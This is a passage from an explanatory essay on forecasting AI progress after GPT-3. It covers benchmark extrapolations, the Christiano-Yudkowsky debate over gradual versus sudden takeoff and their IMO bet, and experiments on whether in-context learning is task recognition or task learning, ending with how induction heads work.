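1. **Rescale the scores.** He put all the few-shot results on a scale from 0, for guessing, to 1, for the best possible score. On a test where guessing gets 25% and the best possible score is 100%, a score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 0.6. Where OpenAI had reported human scores, he set the maximum about 5% above them. For translation he simply guessed a maximum of 55 BLEU.
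2. **Average by category.** He grouped the tests into 11 categories and gave each the same weight, so that ten arithmetic tests counted no more than one set of analogies. This removed much of the acceleration in OpenAI's own average.
3. **Plot the scores against loss.** OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, which was more than the scaling laws recommended for the small ones. These models were therefore unusually good for their size, and a line drawn against model size would understate what larger models could gain. (*Predictions for GPT-N*, another attempt to extend the scores, did use model size.)
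4. **Fit two kinds of curve.** One was a straight line against the logarithm of loss. The other was an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears the maximum. Finnveden thought the S-curve the better central guess, though probably a little pessimistic.
5. **Convert loss into compute and money.** He used the January equation that combines model size and data, assumed that very large models would see each token only once, and multiplied by the price of computing.

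Step 3 depends on Finnveden's stated assumption that two models with the same loss should do about equally well on other tasks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on less.

Finnveden concluded that GPT-3 continued the trend from smaller models without breaking or accelerating it. Arithmetic and the word puzzles were exceptions, which he thought was because they are narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned the trick. Performance on ANLI, an inference test written to make language models fail, had barely begun to improve.

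GPT-3 was one of the eight points used to draw the curves, so its closeness to them does not count as a successful prediction. A rough test can leave it out by using the paper's few-shot averages for two smaller models. On tests other than arithmetic, these were 33.0% at 125 million parameters and 52.4% at 13 billion. A straight line through those two points, plotted against the logarithm of model size, gives about 63% at 175 billion. GPT-3 scored 59.7%, slightly below the line, which is consistent with Finnveden's claim that the average did not jump.

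The curves approached the best possible scores only after at least a thousandfold increase in compute, which would have cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. Finnveden thought models would more likely than not approach those scores with 100,000 to a million times more compute, and expected cheaper hardware and better methods to bring the cost of that down to $1 billion to $10 billion within five to ten years. He noted that the model size needed was close to Cotra's median, and took this as some support for her estimate.

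In April 2022, Google's PaLM offered a first test. It had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) compared its scores with S-curves fitted only to the GPT-3 models:

| Result against the curve | Categories |
|---|---|
| Above | SuperGLUE |
| On it | Common-sense reasoning, reading, and the average of all categories |
| Below | Filling in and completing passages, Winograd schemas, question answering |

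ANLI, for which Finnveden had drawn no curve, also improved a lot. The predicted average was almost exactly right because the errors in individual categories cancelled out.

This was a fairly easy test because PaLM used only about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, while Finnveden's projections extended to a million times as much. An eightfold increase lowers loss by only about 10% under the January compute equation. Finnveden also had to infer PaLM's loss from the model's size and data, because Google had not published it. A broader study by Epoch AI, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), also found a fairly smooth S-shaped relationship between scale and overall performance.

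DeepMind's 2022 correction to the scaling laws then shifted the two methods' timelines in opposite directions. It meant that developers could reach a given loss with less compute, so Finnveden's benchmark milestones should arrive sooner. But a network of a given size needed more data, so training one as large as the brain would take more compute. In a comment on the PaLM comparison, Finnveden recalculated the part of Cotra's model based on brain size and found that the median compute required rose by a factor of about 300.

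### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Finnveden forecast scores for a given amount of compute. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, asked forecasters to predict the best score by a given date, which was harder because they also had to guess how much developers would spend and what new methods they would find. The forecasters already knew about GPT-3, so the contest tests whether knowing about few-shot learning was enough to foresee what came next.

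Steinhardt recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a prediction platform, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each of four benchmarks. They had to predict the best score that any system would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of competition problems with free-form answers, and the best system in 2021 got 6.9% of them right. The first results were:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
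|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |

Both results on the language benchmarks were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted, and it had surprised him too. In 2021 he had thought the forecast of 52% for 2025 was bold, but Google's Minerva model came within two points of it three years early.

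The contest had flaws that may have made the forecasters look worse. Prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, and the website limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

The size of the MATH miss also depended on timing. Google published Minerva's score of 50% on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. If it had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been somewhat too high instead of much too low.

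Minerva's jump came from more than scale. Google had trained it further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. The model also wrote out its reasoning step by step and took the most common answer from many attempts. A curve through the GPT-3 models' scores could not have accounted for these later improvements.

Forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI Forecasting* that by June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These scores were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his July 2022 forecasts, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters' range for MATH included the result, but their median forecast for MMLU, about 72.5%, was again far too low.

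Steinhardt also looked at a separate tournament that asked about scores in 2024. In the first round of forecasts, its "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on other subjects, gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55%. They had apparently not heard of Minerva, which had already nearly reached that level. The tournament's AI experts did better, perhaps partly because more of them knew about Minerva.

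Most of the gain on MATH in 2023 came from sources that Steinhardt had listed in advance. The record rose by 18 points, and he estimated that about 11 came from GPT-4 being a larger and better-trained model and about 8 from training on step-by-step solutions, with a small loss from using less mathematical text. He had expected only some of these improvements to happen within the year. Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, six months before the date for which the 2021 forecasters had predicted 52%.

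## 2021: GPT-3 in the debate over gradual and sudden AI progress

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk, argued about whether AI progress is gradual or sudden, and both used GPT-3 as evidence. Christiano, a researcher who was at OpenAI while it developed GPT-3, expects measurable trends to continue until AI transforms the world. Yudkowsky expects the changes that matter most to happen suddenly, even if the measured trends stay smooth.

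### Two views of takeoff

Christiano set out his view in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output has recently grown by 3 to 4% a year, which doubles it in about 20 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of 19% a year. If he was right, people would live through several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme changes. His main argument was that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone else can build a slightly worse one, which would already be very valuable.

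Yudkowsky answered the essay in an online chat on 14 September 2021, and Christiano then joined in. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript on 22 November (MIRI, 2021). Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse system would come first, but not that its effects would be only slightly smaller (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He gave the example of a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction dies out if each fission leads to 0.999 more on average, and grows if it leads to 1.001. He added that chimpanzees have most of the design of a human brain but have not got 10% of the way to the Moon.

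*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, traces the argument over gradual and sudden AI progress to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist who expected an AI revolution to build up from many inventions over decades.

The two views imply similar forecasts for the near future. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments under the transcript that he and Christiano would both forecast it by extending straight lines for as long as the lines lasted. GPT-3's on-trend loss is therefore little evidence for one view over the other.

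### What each said about GPT-3

Yudkowsky treated GPT-3 as a defeat for people who expected smooth progress. He said that someone comparing it with GPT-2 could remark on how many things "just seemed to simultaneously click". He thought that readers persuaded by Hanson's arguments had been "caught flatfooted" by GPT-3, as they had been by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and its protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. He said that Hanson's side had expected AI systems to stay specialised, and that GPT-3's generality refuted this.

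He did not think this generality went deep. He said GPT-3 had learned a huge number of shallow patterns, which let it handle any problem that can be posed as continuing ordinary human text, and he considered it less intelligent than a chimpanzee. GPT-3 surprised him too, since he admitted that progress from 2015 to 2020 had gone further in his direction than he had expected, "which sure is a case of me being wrong".

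Christiano replied in the comments that GPT-3 was "much (much) closer to my mainline", the future he considered most likely, than to Yudkowsky's. He objected to the word "flatfooted" because neither of them had written down what he expected. Yudkowsky answered that being unsurprised in retrospect was not enough, and credited Dario Amodei with predicting GPT-2 and GPT-3. That prediction is hard to verify, because Amodei's own later account contains no specific forecast of few-shot learning.

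The two also disagreed about precursors. Christiano argued that a new kind of system is disruptive only if its first version arrives after such a system would already be a big deal, and that developers usually build the first version somewhat earlier. His example was Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code-writing model, which he called a radically better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful. GPT-3 fits this pattern fairly well, since GPT-2 could already translate, though badly, from example pairs, and GPT-3's first commercial uses were modest.

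Yudkowsky answered that people can always find a precursor afterwards. He said that an almost critical nuclear pile did exist an hour before the first critical one. This is a fair warning about hindsight, but it applies only partly to GPT-2. OpenAI published GPT-2's scores 15 months before GPT-3's, so nobody had to look for a weaker version afterwards. But people did need hindsight to see that the example pairs were the important part of those tests.

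Near the end of the chat, Christiano asked whether curves of loss against model size would look unusual when a system reached what Yudkowsky called the core of generality. Yudkowsky said his view could still be right if they didn't. He said the decisive technology might at first make no big jump on existing tasks and instead do well on tasks that few people were yet testing. This roughly describes GPT-3, whose loss was on trend and which attracted attention for its few-shot learning. But he said it 16 months after GPT-3 came out, and because his view allowed both smooth and broken curves, neither would be evidence for it.

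Later conversations turned to other systems. On 20 September, in a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was still overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo was. In a later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky noted "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's side in October. Two weeks later he said that EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, falsified Christiano's view of current AI if the reports about it were true.

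### The Penn Treebank chart

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question about the MATH benchmark, supported Christiano in the comments with a chart of the best perplexity on Penn Treebank over time. GPT-3 was the last point. Barnett called it a discontinuity, "but not a very shocking one", because ordinary progress would have reached the same score in another year or two.

AI Impacts' method shows what this claim implies. GPT-3's loss per word on Penn Treebank was 0.56 nats below GPT-2's, and it came out 1.25 years later. If GPT-2 was itself on trend, then:

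years ahead = 0.56 / (usual fall in loss per year) − 1.25

A lead of one year corresponds to a usual fall of about 0.25 nats a year, and a lead of two years to about 0.17. Either lead is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. It is also similar to GPT-3's lead in number of parameters, 10 to 23 months, which suggests that the jump in size accounts for much of the jump on the chart. (Whether a jump that someone bought with a larger budget should count at all is a separate dispute.)

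Barnett's result is consistent with the finding that GPT-3 did worse on this test than a line through the four GPT-2 models would suggest, because Barnett plotted perplexity against date rather than model size. GPT-3's perplexity was disappointing for its size, but a model of that size arrived early.

A lead measured in years also depends on when companies publish. DeepMind trained Gopher in December 2020 and announced it a year later. A commenter discussing Gopher afterward pointed out that GPT-3 would have set no record if Gopher had come out a day before it. The chart would then have shown a larger jump, made by a different company.

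Researchers had used Penn Treebank for years, and OpenAI had reported GPT-2's score on it, so Barnett didn't have to invent a measure after seeing GPT-3's results. He said he often used it because it had plenty of data, and that other tests gave basically the same picture. The chart is therefore a fair test of whether the record on Penn Treebank jumped, but it can show whether GPT-3 as a whole was a jump only if Penn Treebank scores reflected whatever made GPT-3 important.

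It is equally flawed to pick three-digit addition, already knowing that it went from 8% to 80%, to show that GPT-3 was a break with the past. Barnett conceded that someone who searches for discontinuities afterwards will find quite a few. A better procedure is to count every test on a list fixed in advance. Finnveden's average comes closest to this, although OpenAI chose the tests it covers. It shows GPT-3 on trend, while a few narrow tasks jump.

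### Gwern's reply

Barnett had also suggested that GPT-3 impressed people mainly because OpenAI was good at marketing it. Gwern replied that the marketing had consisted of posting a paper, and Barnett withdrew the word. Gwern objected mainly to the chart, writing that GPT-3's impact had "nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank".

Gwern argued in three steps, starting with the point that the existence of a trend doesn't explain why progress continues. In Gwern's account, progress in a field is a series of S-curves, in which each method improves quickly and then levels off, so the overall trend continues only if someone finds the next method in time. Before AlphaGo, progress in Go programs based on tree search alone had stalled, and in 2021 such programs still could not beat human champions. A chart that puts AlphaGo on the old trend line doesn't show that the trend continued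 only because of AlphaGo. Gwern made the same complaint about AI Impacts' treatment of image recognition, paraphrasing it as a claim that deep learning is unimportant because the results follow a trend. That conclusion would not follow, but someone can find that AlexNet was a modest step on a chart without concluding that deep learning is unimportant.

Gwern also argued that a model's perplexity doesn't show which abilities it has. Nothing about the numbers themselves shows that a model at 0.80 bits per character on Penn Treebank will be useful, while one at 0.90 is "largely useless". (GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 per word is about 0.8 bits per character, if a word and its space average five and a half characters.) Gwern imagined asking a forecaster who has only the perplexity trend whether few-shot learning will appear at 0.1 billion, 1 billion or 100 billion parameters, when a model will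 solve Winograd schemas, and how much money a further drop of 0.01 bits is worth. The forecaster can only extend the trend line, which doesn't answer any of these questions.

Gwern believed that the loss can fall smoothly even if abilities appear suddenly, because it averages over hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs. As an invented example, suppose that a thousand abilities appear at model sizes spread evenly along a logarithmic scale, and that each lowers the loss by 0.001 nats. The loss then falls by a full nat in what looks like a straight line. Each drop is too small to pick out, because random differences between training runs are larger than 0.001 nats. The example shows that sudden abilities are compatible with a smooth loss, but not that most abilities are sudden, since a thousand gradual improvements would produce the same line.

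Tamay Besiroglu found Gwern's position inconsistent. Gwern seemed happy to draw straight lines against computing power, and Besiroglu asked why a line over time should be meaningless. Another reply noted that Google had found a nearly straight-line relationship between the perplexity of its chatbot Meena and people's ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were. So at least one quality that users notice tracked perplexity, and Google had published this before GPT-3 came out. Researchers later measured how far such links extend to other tasks.

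Barnett and Gwern were largely answering different questions. Barnett said he was making "purely a point about predictability", meaning how predictable a measured score is at a given date. Gwern asked for anyone who had said in 2018 that few-shot learning would appear about one order of magnitude above 1.5 billion parameters. Barnett answered "No" and called that a far more specific question. Gwern's question is more specific, but it is the one that bears on why GPT-3 surprised people.

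### Smooth measures and the events people care about

Yudkowsky took up Gwern's argument and called the gradualist case a shell game. He said that when abilities jump, gradualists point to a smooth trend underneath and then tell people to expect abilities to change smoothly. He granted that someone could use such trends to predict the jumps if they had already watched AI develop on several other planets and noted the point at which each ability appeared. Since nobody has done that, he thought the trends were of little use for predicting what people want to know.

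Vaniver, another commenter, used Go to explain what was missing. Suppose a chart shows the ratings of Go programs rising in a straight line, with a horizontal line for the best professionals. The programs' wins against those professionals will stay near zero for years and then rise sharply, and a forecaster can estimate when from where the two lines cross. In 2020, a forecaster could extend the Penn Treebank record for language models, but nobody knew where to draw the horizontal line, because nobody knew which score would make a model good enough to sell.

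Barnett replied that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue on the day it goes on sale, so we can learn little about AI from such a jump. He expected GPT-3's revenue to grow smoothly from then on. His reply answers the sales example but not the Go example. If the threshold is a test score or a dangerous ability, a forecaster may mainly want to know when AI will cross it.

Christiano rejected the idea that gradualists can predict only meaningless lines. He said people who work on such models usually extrapolate scores on tasks they care about, and he was willing to forecast benchmarks, the jobs AI would do and what customers would pay for it. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. Yudkowsky answered that he cared about milestones, such as GPT-3 becoming useful through prompting alone, and that milestones are hard to define even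 afterwards.

That milestone is easier to define than he suggested. A forecaster in 2019 could have asked whether, by the end of 2020, a model with 32 examples per test in its prompt would beat a fine-tuned BERT on SuperGLUE, as GPT-3 did. Thinking of the question before seeing the answer would have been harder. Yudkowsky made this point himself when he said that the right milestone is much easier to find "in your rearview mirror".

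Christiano agreed with Gwern that people's surprise at GPT-3 was legitimate and had not come from marketing. He thought the interesting claim in the GPT-3 paper was that scaling trends would continue, whereas pessimists had expected them to break "based on weak arguments". He thought both the individual task graphs and the perplexity graphs supported this claim.

He was right about the loss, but "weak" is too harsh for some of the arguments. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves predicted a breakdown near GPT-3's scale. The claim about individual tasks holds for TriviaQA and few-shot translation, but not for three-digit addition.

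### Whether a missing forecast counts against a view

No one in the discussion could name anyone who had forecast GPT-3's abilities from its scale. Barnett argued that this would count against Christiano's view only if people who shared it had called such abilities impossible or very unlikely. As far as he knew, those people had said nothing about such abilities. He also found it a little suspicious that the things said to improve in jumps were always hard to measure, while the things that improved smoothly were easy to measure.

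Edouard Harris, another commenter, answered both points. Arithmetic is easy to measure, and performance on it jumped. Harris attributed the jump to developers increasing model size in large steps, which can take a model from the bottom of an S-curve to halfway up it between one release and the next, with no warning. As for the silence, he argued that reliably predicting abilities from scale would be extremely valuable, both to companies and to people worried about safety, so those who believed in smooth trends would have made predictions if they could. He concluded that their view did not yet make such predictions possible.

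The conclusion is reasonable for 2020, but the argument has gaps. A company that could predict abilities might keep the method to itself, and Harris noted that OpenAI had in effect bet on a large general improvement and been right. People may also not have tried to predict few-shot learning because few of them had thought about it. Finnveden later tried to predict scores, with mixed results.

GPT-3 does not refute Christiano, because he made no forecast of it rather than a wrong one. But he can claim it as a success only for the trends that somebody could have extended at the time. Yudkowsky is in the same position. He described his attitude to trends as a shrug, since they might continue or might break, and this gave no particular reason to expect few-shot learning or to expect it in 2020.

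Evidence favours one view over another only to the extent that the views gave the result different probabilities, and for GPT-3 nobody had recorded any. Christiano proposed a remedy for the future. They could collect events that Yudkowsky considered 20% likely and Christiano 5% likely. If five such events, independent of one another, all failed to happen, the calculation would be:

```
Yudkowsky's chance of no events:  0.80^5 = 33%
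Christiano's chance of no events: 0.95^5 = 77%
ratio:                            77 / 33 = 2.4
```

An observer who had trusted both equally would then favour Christiano by about 2.4 to 1. Even this modest shift would require five clear disagreements, and the two men found it hard to agree on one.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The one they found concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six problems. Christiano first gave an AI about a 1% chance of winning gold by 2024. Another commenter reported that the Metaculus forecast was about 8% by 2025, and Yudkowsky said his was at least 16%. After looking at past problems and medal thresholds, Christiano raised his estimate to 8%, partly because solving four problems is enough for gold in some years.

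In February 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms of the bet. It covered the contests from 2022 to 2025, and the AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits. No money was involved.

| Outcome in any contest from 2022 to 2025 | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | at least 16% | 8% |
| An AI solves the hardest problem (usually problem 6) | no forecast | 4% |

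Christiano measured the stakes in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log2(16/8), or 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log2(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability for a hard (very sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%.

Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google each announced a gold-level result. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), said that its experimental model worked under contest conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both companies' systems scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. That failure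 fits Christiano's low forecast for the hardest problem. On the prediction market Manifold, the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve as "yes" if either man acknowledged success, and it did after Christiano confirmed the result.

One bit is little evidence, and Yudkowsky had thought the outcome unlikely. Christiano had warned that the bet tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had received little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so a gold medal would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded, well-funded areas. One commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. If so, the result depended at least as much on familiarity with the field as on a theory of takeoff.

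The result is also better evidence about the timing of AI progress than about whether that progress is gradual or sudden. An AI reached gold earlier than Christiano expected, but seemingly without a visible jump in the difficulty of the problems it could solve. Google DeepMind had reported a silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year before the gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved.

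## 2020 to 2026: whether in-context learning was a new ability or one already present

The argument over whether GPT-3 had real precursors depends partly on what the examples in a prompt do for a model, which researchers could test. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the examples only show the model which of the tasks it learned during training the user wants. In task learning, the model learns something new from the examples.

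If GPT-3 mostly recognised tasks, GPT-2 may have had much the same ability, and people lacked only the right prompts for it. If GPT-3 learned tasks, it may have done something that smaller models could not do with any prompt. The two accounts predict different results when someone changes the prompt:

| Change | If the model only recognises the task | If the model learns from the examples |
|---|---|---|
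| Replace the examples with a clear instruction | The score stays about the same | The score falls |
| Give wrong answers in the examples | This matters little | The score falls |
| Use meaningless answers, such as 0 and 1 for "negative" and "positive" | The model can only guess | The model succeeds, given enough examples |
| Ask for a task that was absent from training | The model fails | The model can succeed |

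A model can also do both, in proportions that vary with the task and the size of the model.

### Better instructions and wrong answers

Translation is a good test of the recognition account, because nobody could learn French from ten sentences. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, replaced OpenAI's prompt format with the word "French", a colon and the phrase, then "English" and another colon. On the GPT-3 model that OpenAI sold as Curie, French-to-English scores in BLEU were:

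| Prompt | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, as they reproduced it | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

With the new format, ten examples barely improved the results, and a single example made them worse because the model treated it as part of a continuing story. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the examples mainly helped the model locate a task it had already learned.

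They tested only this task, though, and could not reproduce OpenAI's scores. With 64 examples, OpenAI had reported 36.4 for its 6.7-billion-parameter model and 38.3 for its 13-billion-parameter model. Curie is probably one of these two models, and both scores are above 33.3. The experiment shows that a bad prompt had hidden much of the model's ability to translate, but it does not show that examples were useless.

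*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) kept the example inputs in the prompt but replaced their answers with random ones. It tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Random answers lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

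Other parts of the examples mattered more. Taking the input texts from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points for most of the models tested. Using random English words as the answers lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the answer directly. The examples therefore helped by showing what kind of text and what set of answers to expect, as the recognition account predicts.

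The evidence for this result is weaker for GPT-3 than for the smaller models, because Min and colleagues had the resources to test GPT-3 on only six datasets. Some of the smaller models, including GPT-2, were no better than guessing on many classification datasets when they predicted answers directly, so wrong answers in the examples could hardly lower their scores. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every answer in the examples was wrong.

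### Recognition as Bayesian inference

A theory of how recognition could arise came from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that each training document has a hidden concept that shapes the whole text, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. A model that infers the concept from the start of a document will predict the rest better. The same habit lets it infer what the examples in a prompt have in common:

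p(next word | prompt) = Σ p(next word | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all possible concepts. Their example prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are only two concepts, lists of nationalities and lists of occupations, and the model gives nationalities a 20% chance before it sees any examples. Each example is ten times as likely in a list of nationalities as in a list of occupations. After Marie Curie's name, "Polish" has a probability of 0.6 in a list of nationalities and 0.02 in a list of occupations.

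| Examples | Odds of nationalities to occupations | Chance of nationalities | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 10 to 4 | 71% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 100 to 4 | 96% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 4 | 99.6% | 0.60 |

The model has learned nothing about Marie Curie, even though the last column looks like a learning curve. The column levels off at 0.6, which measures the model's knowledge of her nationality from the start.

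The example also weakens an argument in the GPT-3 paper. Suppose a smaller model infers the task as well as the larger one but knows less, and would give "Polish" a probability of only 0.20 even in a list of nationalities. Three examples then raise the probability of "Polish" from 0.06 to 0.20, a gain of 0.14, compared with 0.46 for the larger model. So the widening gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that larger models learn better from context, could come entirely from larger models knowing more.

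Later theory supports this picture for models trained on a mixture of tasks. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) concluded that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning it. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) proved that uncertainty about which type of task the prompt contains shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, as in the table.

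The theory covers only tasks that appeared in the model's training data. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language with five concepts. The networks used examples well when the prompt came from one of those concepts, but failed when it came from a new one.

The experiment also showed that networks with almost the same loss can differ a lot in how well they use examples in the prompt, so a forecast of loss may not predict that ability. Two Transformers, with 12 and 16 layers, reached the same loss of 1.33 and got 81% and 85% of the answers right with 64 examples, a difference within the margin of error. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but got 96% right.

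### Labels that contradict what the model knows

In 2020, nostalgebraist suggested testing GPT-3 on arithmetic in which familiar symbols have new meanings. Two studies from 2023 ran similar tests using classification.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels in the examples, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative", but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignored the flipped examples would keep its usual score, while the score of one that followed them perfectly would fall from, say, 90% to 10%.

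Small models' scores hardly changed when the examples' labels were flipped. The score of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The scores of the original GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell only to about the level of guessing. The flipped examples could cancel what GPT-3 already knew about the labels without overriding it, so Wei and colleagues classed even the 175-billion-parameter model as "small". A fall to guessing still counts against pure recognition, because a model that ignored how the examples paired texts with labels would have kept its score.

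OpenAI did not publish the size of text-davinci-002, so Google's PaLM, whose three sizes were trained on the same data, allows a cleaner comparison. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions did no better than chance on RTE, the inference test, while the 540-billion version scored well above chance. Further training to follow instructions made PaLM better at learning such arbitrary labels but worse at following flipped ones.

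Pan and colleagues separated recognition from learning more directly. They used 16 classification datasets and three families of models, including GPT-3, with three kinds of label in the examples:

- **Correct labels** let the model use both recognition and learning.
- **Random labels** leave only recognition, because the pairs contain no usable information.
- **Numbers**, assigned afresh for each test question and given without instructions, require learning.

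With random labels, scores stayed roughly flat with larger models and with more examples in the prompt. Given eight examples, GPT-3's smallest commercial version, with 350 million parameters, already scored about 10 points better than guessing. With numbers as labels, small models did about equally badly however many examples they had, while large models improved steeply with more examples. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 needed only 16 examples to match its score with the correct labels.

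These results explain most of the apparent conflict with Min and colleagues, whose experiments mostly used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. Random labels reduce performance more in larger models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), which tested newer LLaMA and Falcon models, likewise found that flipping the labels usually made predictions significantly worse.

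Learning a new set of labels is still modest learning. With two classes, there are only two ways to assign the numbers, so a model that recognises sentiment analysis only has to learn which number means which sentiment. Pan and colleagues say that a model might connect the new labels to concepts from its training, and that this could be an advanced form of recognition. Learning was also weaker on harder tasks. With numbers as labels, GPT-3's scores rose less with model size on inference tests than on sentiment tests.

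### Small models that could do more than they showed

If small models already have an ability that prompting doesn't bring out, a little extra training might reveal it. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, tried this within months of GPT-3's release. They rewrote the SuperGLUE language-understanding questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences and trained ALBERT, a model with 223 million parameters, on 32 labelled examples of each task plus some unlabelled text. It scored 74.1 on the development set, while GPT-3, which was 785 times as large, scored 73.2 with 32 examples in its prompt.

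This training changed ALBERT's parameters, so it was fine-tuning and not in-context learning. The result shows that matching GPT-3's SuperGLUE score did not require a model of GPT-3's size. But the method worked much less well on a 345-million-parameter GPT-2, which averaged 52.0 on three of the tasks, compared with 71.8 for ALBERT. Schick and Schütze also put 32 examples in the prompt of XLNet, another small model, without training it on them, and XLNet did no better than guessing on RTE.

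In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing what GPT-2 itself could do. They trained GPT-2 Large, which has about 770 million parameters, to predict the answer to an input after 16 worked examples of the same task. They then tested it on tasks that were not in this training, with 16 examples in the prompt and no further changes to its parameters.

| Tasks in the test | GPT-2 Large, no examples | GPT-2 Large, 16 examples | After training to use examples |
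|---|---|---|---|
| 26 tasks with little data | 34.8 | 38.2 | 43.3 |
| 20 classification tasks | 34.2 | 37.4 | 43.4 |
| 22 question-answering tasks | 40.2 | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| 8 inference tasks | 25.5 | 34.0 | 49.0 |

The extra training did not help on paraphrase detection. But with a different scoring method, which measures how likely the input is given each possible answer, the trained GPT-2 averaged 49.1 on the 26 tasks, slightly above the 48.6 of GPT-J, a model nearly eight times as large without the extra training.

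This suggests that GPT-2 was close to using examples much better, but it is not evidence that GPT-2 was close to learning new tasks. The 2022 study with random answers also tested this trained model, and random answers lowered its score by less than one point. The training had made GPT-2 better at identifying which task it was given, but it still used almost nothing from the pairing of inputs and answers.

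### How an induction head works

The experiments so far treat the model as a black box. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of a Transformer that perform in-context learning. They focused on attention heads, which let a model bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

An induction head completes patterns that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and each word is a token.

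1. In an early layer, another head attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The word "sat" now has the record "follows cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the current token, the second "cat", and looks for an earlier token with the record "follows cat". It finds "sat".
3. It copies "sat" forward, which makes "sat" more likely as the next token.

In symbols, the rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It works for any tokens A and B, even in random sequences that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models use looser versions that match similar tokens instead of identical ones. They found one head of this kind that helped with translation and could connect an English phrase with the matching French one.

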